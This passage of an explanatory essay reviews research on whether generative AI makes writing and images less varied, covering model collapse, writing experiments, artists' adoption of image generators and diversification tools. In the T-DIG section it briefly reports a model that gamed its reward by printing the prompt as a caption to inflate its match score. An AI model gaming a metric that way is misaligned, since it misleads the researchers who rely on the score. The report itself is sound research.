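A toy generator shows the difference. Suppose it learns only the average and variance of the viewer's distance from the tower in 100 photographs of lighthouses. It makes 100 pictures, and the next generator learns from those. A sample of 100, measured around its own average, has on average 1 per cent less variance than its source, because it misses some of the extremes. If every generation learns only from the one before, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of the variance is left after 100 generations. If each generation learns from the photographs and all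 the pictures generated so far, generation k loses only one part in 100k² of the remaining variance, and 98 per cent of the original is left after 100 generations.

That calculation assumes a generator that samples faithfully, and commercial image generators don't. In the simple case that Bradley and Nakkiran worked out, guidance at a strength of 3 cut the variance by more than half. The table compares a faithful generator with one that halves the variance whenever it makes pictures:

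| What each generation learns from | Variance left after 100 generations: faithful generator | Variance left after 100 generations: generator that halves variance |
|---|---|---|
| The last generation's pictures only | 37% | almost none |
| All photographs and pictures so far | 98% | 11% |
| The same, plus 100 fresh photographs each time | over 99% | 67% |

Keeping the old photographs in the training set isn't enough to preserve variety if the new pictures are less varied than their source. With a steady supply of fresh photographs, the loss levels off at about a third. Real generators learn far more than one number, so the percentages mean little, but the table shows why the supply of new human work matters more than whether some training pictures are synthetic.

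Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), arguing that even around 1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That is a milder outcome than the earlier warnings described, since a model that stops improving doesn't necessarily get worse or less varied.

None of these loops accounts for developers choosing what they train on. Some, like Krea, exclude generated pictures. Others, like the developers of Olmo 3, deliberately train on model output, which can make a model's own output less varied in a single generation, even before generated content becomes common on the web.

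## What happens to variety when people write with AI

People who write with AI often take an idea from it, rewrite its draft or ask it for changes, and their own contributions could restore some of the variety that AI output lacks. Researchers have tested this mostly with short pieces of writing, because almost anyone can write a story in 20 minutes.

### Why a shared source makes writers more alike

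Twenty people who each write a sea story alone will draw on different sources, such as a film, a ferry crossing or an uncle in the navy. If all twenty first ask a language model for an idea, many will get similar suggestions. They will also tend to stay close to those suggestions, which psychologists call anchoring.

A simple formula shows how these two effects combine. Leave aside what all sea stories share, and treat each story as a mixture of the suggestion its writer received and ideas that nobody else had. Then:

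similarity of two stories = w₁ × w₂ × r

Here r is the similarity between the two suggestions, and each w is the similarity between a story and its own suggestion. If r is 0.9 and both writers stay close to their suggestions, with each w at 0.8, the similarity between the stories is about 0.58. If both writers rewrite until each w is 0.5, it falls to about 0.23. If each w stays at 0.8 but r is only 0.2, it falls to about 0.13. So writers can keep their stories varied by moving away from similar suggestions or by starting from different ones.

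### Better stories that are more alike

Much of the later research builds on an experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, set on the open seas, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest language model, and a third could request up to five. About 88 per cent of those who could ask for an idea did so. Participants couldn't paste the ideas into their stories or change the prompt, which was the same for everyone writing about the same setting.

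Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI. Stories from the five-idea group scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness than stories people wrote alone. With one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 per cent. The novelty scores reflect readers' impressions, not a measured difference from earlier stories. Usefulness covered a story's fit with its audience and its potential to become a published book. Readers also found the AI-assisted stories more enjoyable, though no funnier.

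Less creative writers gained the most from AI ideas. Before writing, everyone took a creativity test that asks for ten unrelated words. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised their stories' ratings by 10.7 per cent for novelty, 11.5 per cent for usefulness and up to 26.6 per cent for how well written they were. That put them level with the high scorers, whose ratings AI hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas made the best stories better than what creative people wrote alone.

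The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. On a 100-point scale, access to one AI idea moved a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and access to five moved it 0.72 points closer. These shifts are small, about a tenth of the gap between the most and least typical stories that people wrote alone. There was also direct evidence of anchoring, as stories by writers with AI access were about 5 per cent closer to the idea they had seen than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

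Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer who takes an AI idea gets better ratings, but everyone who reads or publishes stories gets less variety. If writers notice the better ratings, more of them will use AI, and stories will become even more alike.

The experiment shows the private gain and the shared loss, but not the spiral. Each reader saw only six stories, two for each setting, which was too few to tire of a plot. In a bookshop, the tenth similar pirate story would probably sell worse than the first, giving writers a reason to avoid the common idea. Whether there is a dilemma therefore depends on how much writers gain by being different.

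OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, and users can now talk to a model at length instead of pressing a button for an idea. But the pattern has also appeared in another set-up. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which ideas that people developed with ChatGPT were more alike than ideas from people working without AI.

### What editing and incentives change

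Doshi and Hauser suggested that a later study could reward writers for novelty. Jo and Raghavan (2026) did so in two trials, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. They registered their design and main analyses in advance. In one trial, 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words. In the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial wrote alone. The other half had to use OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at least once, through a chat window beside their text.

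The researchers also divided participants by how they could earn a bonus. They told the originality group to imagine a competition with thousands of entries, in which only the most original, at most the top quarter, would win a bonus. The quality group would earn a bonus for meeting a marking scheme, however many others met it. The scheme covered organisation, grammar, spelling and punctuation for stories, and clarity and accurate information about the camera for pitches.

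Among people with the assistant, 91 per cent of those writing stories and 83 per cent of those writing pitches asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, even though participants had spent up to five minutes outlining their own story before they could use AI. Many stories began "I woke up in", or opened with the narrator's name and a description of their character.

Participants rarely submitted these drafts unchanged. The table shows how much higher the average similarity was among the AI drafts, and among the submitted texts, than among texts people wrote alone for the same kind of bonus. The similarity scores come from one of the seven embedding models the researchers used.

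| | Stories, quality bonus | Stories, originality bonus | Pitches, quality bonus | Pitches, originality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.173 | 0.157 |
| Submitted text | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.030 |
| Share of extra similarity that remained | 32% | 20% | 68% | 19% |

The extra similarity among AI-assisted texts fell by between a third and four-fifths from the first draft to the submitted text. In 19 of 28 comparisons across the seven embedding models, though, the AI-assisted texts were still significantly more alike than unaided ones. The wording of the stories became about as varied as in unaided writing, but their plots and style remained more alike.

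The effect of the originality bonus is clear only for the pitches. Among people with the assistant, the originality group's pitches were more varied than the quality group's when measured with six of the seven embedding models. The stories mostly showed the same pattern, but each group had only 50 people and the difference could be chance. The first AI drafts were about equally similar to each other under both bonuses, so the originality bonus mainly changed what people did with the drafts. In terms of the formula, it lowered w and left r almost unchanged.

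The two groups differed in more than the word "originality", because only one competed for scarce bonuses. Jo and Raghavan therefore treat the result as a comparison between two kinds of market, which can't show whether competition alone would have had the same effect.

To see where the extra variety came from, they measured how much of each submitted text matched the AI's wording. They counted matching runs of ten tokens in the stories and three in the shorter pitches, ignoring any run that the participant had typed into the prompt first. Most people kept either a lot of the AI's text or very little. The median pitch in the quality group took 87 per cent of its text from the AI, against 67 per cent in the originality group. Stories that kept little of the AI's text were about as varied as unaided ones, while those that kept a lot were much more alike. People chose how much to keep, so this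 comparison can't prove that keeping less caused the variety, but it fits the anchoring explanation well.

Jo and Raghavan conclude that much of the recovered variety came from people's own editing. Better prompting doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50 per cent longer on their prompts than the quality group, without a matching gain in variety. Pitch writers in the originality group did barely any extra prompting but gained a lot of variety.

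An AI judge, GPT-6 Luna, marked every text on the quality group's scheme, and the originality groups scored somewhat lower for polish, with or without the assistant. One person independently marked 40 of the stories and came within a point of the judge's total, out of eight, on 39 of them. Weaker writing doesn't explain the extra variety, because the originality group's pitches were more varied than the quality group's even among pitches with the same mark. The scheme was designed not to measure how interesting a text is, and nobody rated that separately, so it's unclear whether the more varied texts were better to read.

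Rewarding people for standing out reduces the social dilemma without removing it. They use less of the shared text, but doing so takes effort, and the bonuses in this experiment weren't enough to make AI-assisted writing as varied as unaided writing.

### Why experienced users were more alike

People who kept more of the AI's text reported more experience writing with AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, heavy adopters among the story writers averaged 1.84 and light adopters averaged 1.26. Among the pitch writers, the averages were 2.14 and 1.68. One would expect the opposite if practice taught people to get more individual results.

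Jo and Raghavan suggest that familiarity increases trust in the tool. Heavy adopters were more likely to keep asking for partial changes to a draft, which leaves the AI's version as the base. Light adopters were more likely to request full drafts and then make far fewer further attempts. Some disliked what they read, and one, a novelist, objected to using AI in creative writing at all. Experienced users did not write more sophisticated prompts than other people.

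The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and couldn't assign experience at random. People who like AI prose probably use AI more, so their taste could explain both their experience and the similarity of their texts. Experienced users may also have wanted something other than variety, such as an easier task. Even so, heavy adopters often described the result as their own and said they had adapted the text to their taste. A writer can therefore feel in control of a text that closely resembles other people's.

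### Where a person joins the work

A person and a model can also divide a job into stages. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six steps: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. Some chains used only people and some used only copies of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. In the others, people took one of the four roles and the model did the rest. The researchers analysed 427 story versions, written from four prompts with contributions from 333 people. Another 227 people rated the versions for creativity.

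On a seven-point scale, the all-AI stories averaged 5.10 for creativity and the all-human ones 4.35. The human stories were far more varied, however. The table gives the average distance between stories written from the same prompt:

| Who did the work | Average distance between stories |
|---|---|
| People at every stage | 0.53 |
| A person revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
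| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| A person reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
| AI at every stage | 0.19 |

Reviewers added almost nothing to variety, because they could only comment on a story, and the model that revised it mostly kept the plot and reworded it. Revisers added the most, since no AI step followed their final changes. Planners added nearly as much, and the difference could be chance. Planners work before there is any AI text to anchor on, and they give the model a different starting point for each story. In the formula, planning lowers r and revising lowers w.

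Before AI revision, drafts based on human plans were about as varied as drafts that people wrote from AI plans. Two rounds of AI revision removed more variety from the human-written drafts. Li and colleagues recommend human planning as the best balance, since it kept creativity ratings near the all-AI level. Human revision may lower those ratings, since human-revised stories averaged only 4.54. But with about two dozen chains of each kind, the differences in creativity between the four roles weren't statistically reliable.

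An AI model also labelled the changes at each step of the all-human and all-AI chains. People dropped or transformed parts of the plot more often than the AI, which mostly reworded and elaborated. Two separate all-AI chains that began with the same prompt each produced a story about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for a lost daughter.

The study probably exaggerated how alike the AI chains were, because the researchers ran the model with fairly low randomness and the same random seed each time. When they raised the randomness and varied the seed, the AI stories differed more from one another, but still less than the human ones did.

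For an illustrator, planning is like working out the concept and composition before a generator finishes the picture, while reviewing is like commenting on generated covers as an art director. The chain experiment suggests that planning would keep more variety, though it tested only stories.

### What people ask the model to do

Variety depends on what people ask AI to do as well as the stage at which they use it. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the American electoral college in three ways. One prompt asked it to improve the essay, another asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and a third told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. A larger model, GPT-5, then scored every version on overall quality and five structural features.

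Average quality rose from 2.69 out of 6 to between 4.23 and 4.74. The variance in scores for cohesion, meaning how well the parts of an essay connect, fell by 68 to 78 per cent across the three prompts. With the simple request, the least cohesive third of the essays rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5 and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.40 points to 0.05.

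The variance of scores for depth of argument fell by about half when the prompt was vague or gave the model a free hand, but nearly doubled when the prompt asked for a stronger argument. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that sameness depends on how people use AI and isn't built into the technology.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. No student used AI in this study, so it shows only what a model does to essays in a single pass, with nobody accepting or rejecting the changes. Unlike the other experiments, it measures how widely the marks are spread. Marks for cohesion, for example, don't show whether two essays make the same argument. The human essays also averaged only 2.13 out of 5 for depth, which left little room for marks to vary below the average.

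Some of the lost variety was in how easy the essays were to follow, which few teachers would want to preserve. The loss of variety in originality of structure is more worrying. On that measure, the 34 most unusual essays fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while the least unusual rose from 1.00 to 1.72. These figures probably overstate the effect, because scores selected for being extreme are likely to move somewhat towards the middle anyway.

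### Groups that mix people and AI

Two experiments suggest that adding AI to a group does not always narrow its range. In Li, Marjieh and colleagues' *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), players tried to guess a hidden word such as "compass" and received a score for how close in meaning each guess was. After every ten guesses, the next player received the best one as a hint. Groups that were about half people and half AI (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) had the highest average scores. Human-only groups caught up only in the last two rounds, and AI-only groups scored lowest.

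In 99 per cent of the AI-only groups' rounds, the model stayed near the hint, however poor it was, whereas people given a weak hint more often tried something unrelated. In each game, 37 per cent of the AI-only groups' guesses were different words, compared with 58 per cent in the mixed groups. Human groups were more varied than either. Playing with people also made the model's own guesses more varied. Groups that combined Gemini with an OpenAI model scored higher than groups using either model alone, but lower than groups that included people.

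So the mixed groups succeeded without being the most varied, and they kept enough variety to escape a bad hint. However, the game has a hidden right answer, which writing and illustration do not have.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged 879 people and copies of GPT-4o in grids of 25. In each of 25 rounds, every participant picked a neighbour's story, elaborated on it and passed it on. Every grid began with the same short story about a man named John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

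The AI-only grids started out the most varied but gradually became less so, while the mixed grids started lower and ended as the most varied. The all-human grids were the least varied on average, because people tended to keep John, the cat and the key. The AI stories dropped John but often turned to similar themes, with words such as "cosmic" and "celestial". A separate group of raters gave the AI-only stories an average of 3.57 out of 5 for creativity, against 2.48 for the all-human ones and 2.33 for the mixed ones. The mixed grids' ratings rose by about a quarter of a point between the first rounds and the last, but the AI-only stories were still rated higher.

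The all-human grids had low variety, the opposite of the result in the writing chains. The starting point probably explains much of the difference. People in the writing chains began with an open prompt and made their own plans, while everyone in the grids began with the same finished story and was told to elaborate on it. People anchor on shared material no matter who wrote it, so a publisher who sends the same detailed brief to ten human illustrators may get ten similar covers. Shiiku and colleagues also measured variety by the words each story used, which is more sensitive to new vocabulary than to new plots.

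### What laboratory tasks leave out

Nearly all of these participants were amateurs doing one short task for a few pounds or dollars. Doshi and Hauser point out that they didn't study professional writers, who could benefit in other ways, such as speed. Professionals also bring their own habits, style and past work to the job, so they start from a different place than the model does. But Jo and Raghavan found that their more experienced AI users relied on it more. A single session can't show whether years of daily use would strengthen that reliance or teach people to resist it.

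Each experiment also fixed the model, the task and the way people could use AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticizes the whole field for this and argues that researchers need to study how variety changes over time under many arrangements. In everyday use, people choose among several models, but this may not add much variety, since Wenger and Kenett found that models from different companies gave very similar answers.

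The experiments may also overstate how much people's unaided writing varies. Writers in a laboratory have no bestseller to imitate or house style to follow, so their stories may vary more than published ones. None of the experiments included editors, who would probably turn down a story about a researcher's lost daughter if they had just accepted another.

AI may affect variety differently in pictures than in text. Doshi and Hauser note that almost everyone has practice in writing, while many people have little in drawing, so AI ideas might help them less with a picture. The writers in Jo and Raghavan's trials recovered much of their variety by editing their stories by hand, while extra effort on prompts did little to increase it. A client who can't draw can change a generated picture only by prompting again.

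## What happens to novelty when artists adopt image generators

Artists' online pages are a better place to look for lasting effects than laboratory studies, in which writers spend half an hour on an assigned task. Artists who post pictures online choose their own subjects, publish only what they like and continue for months. The largest studies compare artists who adopted image generators with artists who did not.

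### More pictures, more favourites, less novelty

The first large study was Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024). It covers over 4 million works by more than 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site, including about 5,800 known AI users. Zhou and Lee identified the AI users by tags such as "Midjourney" and by posts in AI art communities, and dated each user's adoption from the first such post. They then compared how each adopter's work changed after that date with how other artists' work changed over the same months.

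Artists who adopted AI posted about 7 extra pictures in the first month, a rise of roughly half, and about 15 extra in the second, which doubled their usual output. The gain later settled at about 25 per cent. Their pictures also became more popular, with the share of views that led to a favourite rising from about 2 per cent before adoption to about 3 per cent by the sixth month. This counts against the claim that AI makes work mediocre, at least by the taste of the site's users.

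Zhou and Lee measured novelty by comparing each month's pictures with everything posted before. They measured subject novelty by comparing embeddings of descriptions a program wrote for each picture, and visual novelty by comparing embeddings of the pictures themselves. A watercolour and a photograph of the same lighthouse would have much the same subject but look different.

Among adopters, average subject novelty fell and peak subject novelty rose, though the rise was only marginally significant. Average and peak visual novelty both fell. Peak subject novelty could have risen without anyone becoming more inventive. If novelty scores follow a bell curve, the most novel of 10 pictures will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the most novel of 25 about 2. An artist who posts 25 pictures instead of 10 could therefore become slightly less novel on average and still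 reach a higher peak.

The fall in visual novelty is easier to explain. Zhou and Lee suggest that adopters each settle on one look, partly because they use formulaic prompts and models fine-tuned to reproduce a particular style. Their measure would also fall if adopters' pictures became more alike, because each month's pictures join the collection that later ones are compared with. A glossy generated portrait might have been unusual on the site in mid-2022 and ordinary a year later.

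Artists who explored more novel subjects with AI tended to earn more favourites, whatever their earlier record. Those whose pictures had looked most unusual before AI tended to lose favourites when they made their visuals even more unusual. This is a correlation, but it suggests that viewers on this site were more receptive to unusual subjects than to unusual visual styles.

### Productivity and dilution

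A site can gain novel pictures while becoming less novel on average. For example, an artist might post 10 pictures a month, 2 of them novel, and then post 25 a month with a generator, 3 of them novel. The share of novel pictures would fall from 20% to 12%.

| | Pictures | Novel pictures | Share that are novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a generator | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| With a generator | 25 | 3 | 12% |
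| With a generator, if the old share had held | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| With a generator, cut at random to 10 pictures | 10 | 1.2 | 12% |

Making more pictures adds novel ones (the productivity effect), but the lower share of novel pictures offsets some of that gain (the dilution effect). Here the productivity effect is larger, so the artist makes one more novel picture than before. However, about one in eight pictures on the artist's page is now novel, down from one in five.

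In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) measured both effects among 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023. They matched adopters with non-adopters who had similar records, including how much they had posted before the early image generator Midjourney came out in February 2022. They repeated the comparison with 1,000 different selections of artists.

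The study uses a strict definition of a novel picture. Each picture's subject is placed like a pin on a board, with similar subjects close together. A rubber band stretched around all the pins would bend only at the outermost ones, and only those count as novel. The actual measure uses five dimensions instead of two, and each group's board starts with the subjects of 21,384 fine-art paintings, so that familiar subjects such as still lifes don't count as novel.

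This definition of novelty can exclude much original work. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Picasso's blend of Western and African art might fall inside the band, because a combination of known things tends to lie between them. The keeper's hand against the rattling window might also fall inside, somewhere between hands and windows. An incoherent picture could fall outside, since this kind of novelty doesn't measure merit.

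After Midjourney's release, adopters found about 2.2 per cent more of these outermost subjects than non-adopters. Adopters also produced more pictures, so the researchers randomly removed about 48 per cent of the adopters' pictures to match the non-adopters' output. In the remaining pictures, adopters had 2.1 per cent fewer outermost subjects than non-adopters. The gap between the two results, about 4.3 percentage points, is the productivity effect. The researchers found no sign of further benefit from people and generators working together.

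Adopters posted nearly twice as many pictures but found only about 2 per cent more of the outermost subjects. Doubling the number of pictures doesn't double the number of outermost subjects, though, whoever makes them. The comparison at equal numbers of pictures avoids this problem, and the shortfall there was small, much smaller than in the table. Even that comparison may slightly overstate the shortfall, because an artist who had to halve their output would drop the dullest pictures first, while the researchers dropped pictures at random.

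Dilution also affected some artists more than others. Artists who had explored few subjects before adopting AI increased their output most, and found many more novel subjects as a result. Those who had already explored many subjects posted about as much as before, and seem to have found novel subjects at their old rate.

### Who found the new subjects

Before image generators, the top 10 per cent of the eventual adopters accounted for nearly 35 per cent of their group's outermost subjects. Their share rose after Midjourney's release, then fell to about 23 per cent in the second half of 2023. Among non-adopters, the top 10 per cent kept a share above 30 per cent throughout. Zhou and colleagues call the leading fifth "masterminds" and everyone else the "hive mind". They use "hive mind" to mean many occasional contributors, whereas *Artificial Hivemind* uses the idea to mean many similar answers.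 The masterminds posted 4.4 times as many pictures as the others, which explains part of their lead.

The researchers link the later spread to Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in October 2022. Anyone could download it, fine-tune it on a niche subject, or add tools that controlled a figure's pose or the depth of a scene. Midjourney, which users could not modify, had brought no immediate expansion. The explanation is plausible, but the timing is weak evidence for it. In Zhou and Lee's data, nearly all adoption came after May 2022, which means few artists could have been using AI when Midjourney first appeared. After that, the number of artists using AI grew, the tools improved and open models appeared, all at about the same time, and the study can't separate their effects.

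### What people type

An image generator fills in whatever a prompt doesn't specify, so people who type the same words leave the same choices to the model. Users of the early tools already relied on stock wording. In a sample of Stable Diffusion prompts analysed in *What is in a Text-to-Image Prompt* (2023), 63 per cent mentioned ArtStation, a portfolio site for digital artists, and 41 per cent named a single Polish painter, Greg Rutkowski. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) studied over 3 million prompts and found that people mostly described surface appearance. Many asked for popular things such as fantasy art, colouring books and Christmas cards, which suggests recreation more than professional work.

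De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2024), in *Patterns of Creativity*, scored prompts by how rare their topics and combinations of topics were. They compared 1.8 million prompts from Stable Diffusion's own chat server with an equal number from CivitAI, a site where people share fine-tuned versions of the generator. Common themes dominated both collections. On CivitAI, nearly 70 per cent of prompts fell into the lowest of three groups for thematic originality. A program set the boundaries between groups from the scores themselves, so "low" means low for this collection. Subjects too unusual to appear on the list of topics did not raise a prompt's score.

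The researchers also tested whether the wording of prompts affected the pictures, comparing 975 portraits from the chat server made with common words and 975 made with rare ones. The rare-word portraits lay about 25 per cent further from the centre of their clusters. On CivitAI, the best predictors of likes were female subjects, striking camera angles and fantasy elements. Originality of wording or theme mattered less, so people seeking likes had little reason to depart from the formula.

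A larger study by the same pair, *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), covered CivitAI prompts from October 2023 to April 2024. They removed exact repeats and checked about 2.5 million of the remaining prompts. Two-thirds were near-duplicates, meaning they shared at least 16 of their first 20 words with another prompt. The monthly proportion rose from around 70 per cent in late 2023 to over 83 per cent in April.

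Much of that rise probably reflects one popular model, Pony Diffusion XL, whose users typed a string of quality ratings such as "score_9" to get good results. These tags were absent before February 2024 and appeared in about 40 per cent of that month's prompts. The comparison ignored everything after the twentieth word, so two prompts that opened with the same tags could count as near-duplicates even if they asked for different scenes. The two-thirds figure therefore reflects how people phrased their requests more than what they wanted.

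The variety of the pictures, measured by the Vendi score, rose until February 2024 and then fell as the wording of prompts became less varied. Groups of similar prompts that shared more words tended to have more similar pictures, but the correlation was only 0.33. The models' defaults also mattered, and pictures made from the most common prompt formula often showed blue eyes that nobody had requested. CivitAI is an unusual sample of visual culture, since 73 per cent of its pictures in April 2024 were rated above PG-13.

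Newer tools require less jargon, but people still tend not to check whether a result is unusual. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) examines 73 websites that graduate students built with Lovable, a program that makes websites from plain-language requests. Each student worked for a different real business, and the marking scheme rewarded original design. One analysis grouped 64 of the 73 sites into six types, though the number of types ranged from three to twelve under other analysis settings.

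Nine students recorded their sessions and thought aloud. They made 440 spoken judgments of what Lovable produced, typically "good" or "cool", and mentioned originality in 3.4 per cent of them. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show that Lovable made the sites alike, and websites were already converging before generative AI. The students' oversight is understandable, because each could see only one site and the resemblance was visible only to someone who could see all 73.

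### Building on other people's pictures

Artists also start from each other's pictures. Artbreeder, a site for mixing images with AI, holds daily "remix parties" in which it posts one picture and users make new versions of any entry. This is like the game of telephone between two programs, except that people choose what to pass on. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analyses 130,882 pictures from 368 parties held between April 2024 and May 2025.

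Pictures became very slightly less novel as a party went on and drifted towards favourite themes such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. A picture posted one standard deviation later scored about 0.01 standard deviations lower for novelty, whereas a one standard deviation increase in the novelty of its source pictures raised its score by 0.46. Combining pictures that differed more from each other also raised novelty a little. The drift looks much smaller with people choosing than it did between two programs, although the experiments measured it differently.

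The researchers also estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty raised likes by about 4 per cent but cut remixes by about 1 per cent. The same increase in visual complexity cut remixes by about 7 per cent. Youngblood and colleagues compare remixers to hip-hop producers, who often sample plain drum breaks because they are easy to alter. Their model explained only 9 per cent of the variation in remixing, so the pattern is suggestive at best. If it holds, users can like a site's most novel pictures while tending to base new ones on plainer pictures.

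### Adopters, bystanders and old tools

These artists chose for themselves whether to use AI, so a burst of enthusiasm could have led someone both to post more and to try a new tool, making the tool look like the cause of the extra posts. Zhou and Lee ran several checks for such bursts, and their results held. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether hidden AI use among the non-adopters could change their findings. Their main results held with up to 30 per cent of the comparison group secretly using AI, although the estimated effects roughly halved. They still say their evidence suggests cause and effect but does not prove it.

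AI may also change the work of non-adopters, which is another problem with comparing adopters to them. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site. Illustrators more exposed to competition from AI began avoiding the tags common on AI pictures, and drew characters from a wider range of franchises. If non-adopters elsewhere did the same, adopters would look less novel by comparison even if their own work hadn't changed. Their site as a whole would also have lost less variety than the adopters' figures suggest.

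All these sites reward popularity, so an artist who sees a portrait collect favourites has a reason to post another like it, with or without AI. Zhou and colleagues' sample consists mainly of hobbyists, who can post whatever they like. A professional illustrator working to a brief has less freedom over the subject, and the client may reject repetitive work.

The two studies of adoption also describe tools that better ones have replaced. Early versions of Stable Diffusion needed phrases such as "highly detailed" and "8k" to produce a good picture, which explains some of the uniformity in prompts. Current generators work from ordinary sentences and can revise a picture on request, so artists have more ways to depart from the first result. But a service that rewrites prompts may add stock phrases even when the user leaves them out.

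## How to get less typical results from a finished model

Illustrators and clients can change what they give a commercial generator, how many results they ask for and what they do with those results. They can't retrain it, and most can't change its guidance setting. Researchers have built tools that get more varied output from a finished model.

Papers on these methods use the word "diversity" for two different gains. One is spread, meaning how much the pictures in a set differ from one another, which helps an art director who wants eight ideas for a cover. The other is distance from the model's usual answer, which helps anyone who wants a cover unlike everyone else's. A fuller prompt can increase distance while reducing spread. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* reports that longer prompts make the pictures in a set more alike.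 A publisher who wants a lighthouse cover and spends three paragraphs describing the storm from inside the lamp room will get six similar pictures, but they won't look much like the white towers that other publishers get from five words.

### Saying what should vary

*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users say how generated images should differ. A user types a prompt, looks at four pictures, and describes the variation they want, such as different dog breeds or "crazy endings that would surprise them". A language model writes four new prompts that differ in that respect, and the image generator makes one picture from each. The generator stays the same, so the method also works with commercial products.

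The researchers trained the language model by rewarding it when the four pictures differed in the requested way. With that reward alone, the pictures had little to do with the original prompt, and their score for matching it fell from 0.87 to 0.23. After the researchers added penalties for mismatched pictures and overlong prompts, the language model learned to have the original prompt printed inside the picture as a caption, which raised the matching score. A further penalty, based on predicted human preference, stopped this.

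A test of the finished tool used 405 requests from 58 people and four public generators. Variety of the kind requested rose to 2.3 times the default on average, while the match with the prompt fell by less than 2 per cent. The default variety was very low, though. On Qwen-Image, a set of four ordinary pictures was equivalent to about 1.4 different ones, and the tool raised that to about 2.1. On a scale of 1 to 10, people rated the variety of the tool's sets 7.4 to 8.3 on average, depending on the generator, and that of ordinary sets 2.4 to 3.9.

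Much of this gain is possible without the special training. A language model without that training, given the same instructions, raised variety to between 1.4 and 2.2 times the default. In a smaller test on GPT Image 2, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced about 70 per cent of the trained tool's gain. An illustrator can therefore get much of the benefit by asking a chatbot for four prompts that differ in one specified way.

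The method worked badly for camera angle and framing, and Khanuja and colleagues say prompts alone can't fix this. This is a serious limitation for illustrators, because viewpoint and framing are a large part of composition.

### Pushing pictures apart inside the generator

A generator that makes eight pictures at once normally makes each one independently. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* describes feature self-guidance, which compares the pictures while they are still mostly noise. At each step, the generator FLUX.1-dev passes every unfinished picture through 57 processing blocks. After the second block, each picture is represented by a list of numbers, called features, that carries much of its rough content. In the early steps, which settle the layout, the program measures how similar the eight lists are and makes 30 small adjustments to reduce the similarity.

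Features pushed too far apart no longer correspond to a sensible picture. The program therefore runs them through the same block again, which pulls them back towards normal values. It then mixes 40 per cent of the corrected version with 60 per cent of the pushed-apart one. The remaining blocks and steps work as usual.

The table compares this with other ways of getting eight pictures from FLUX.1-dev. The Vendi score again measures variety, and CLIPScore measures how well the pictures match the prompt.

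| Method | Vendi score (out of 8) | CLIPScore | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary samples | 2.77 | 32.4 | 1.59 s |
| Feature self-guidance | 3.57 | 32.1 | 1.70 s |
| Start 128 pictures, keep a varied 8 | 3.61 | 32.4 | 4.55 s |
| Add noise to the prompt's embedding (CADS) | 7.31 | 18.1 | 1.59 s |

Feature self-guidance gives almost as much variety as choosing from 128 candidates, in well under half the time. Its pictures scored slightly lower than ordinary samples for predicted human preference (22.9 against 23.4). CADS scored by far the highest for variety because its pictures had little to do with the prompt, so a variety score means little without a measure of whether the pictures match the prompt.

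The result for CADS may also make it look worse than it is. Khanuja and colleagues ran it with the same main settings and found that it reduced the match with the prompt by only 3 to 9 per cent. The two teams' results differ even on two sizes of the same generator, FLUX.2 Klein. One team may have set CADS up badly, a common risk when researchers run a rival's method.

The gains also depend on the generator. The Vendi score rose from 2.14 to 2.73 on a small, fast version of FLUX.2, but only from 3.50 to 3.65 on Qwen-Image. The method needs access to the generator's inner workings, so customers of a closed service can't add it themselves. It also compares only pictures in the same batch, so if two publishers typed the same prompt, each would get a more varied set, but the two sets could still resemble each other.

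### Sketches, reference pictures and fine-tuning

Users can make their results differ from other people's by giving the model material that others don't have, such as their own sketch or reference photograph. A sketch sets the viewpoint and layout, and a photograph shows what a particular person or object looks like.

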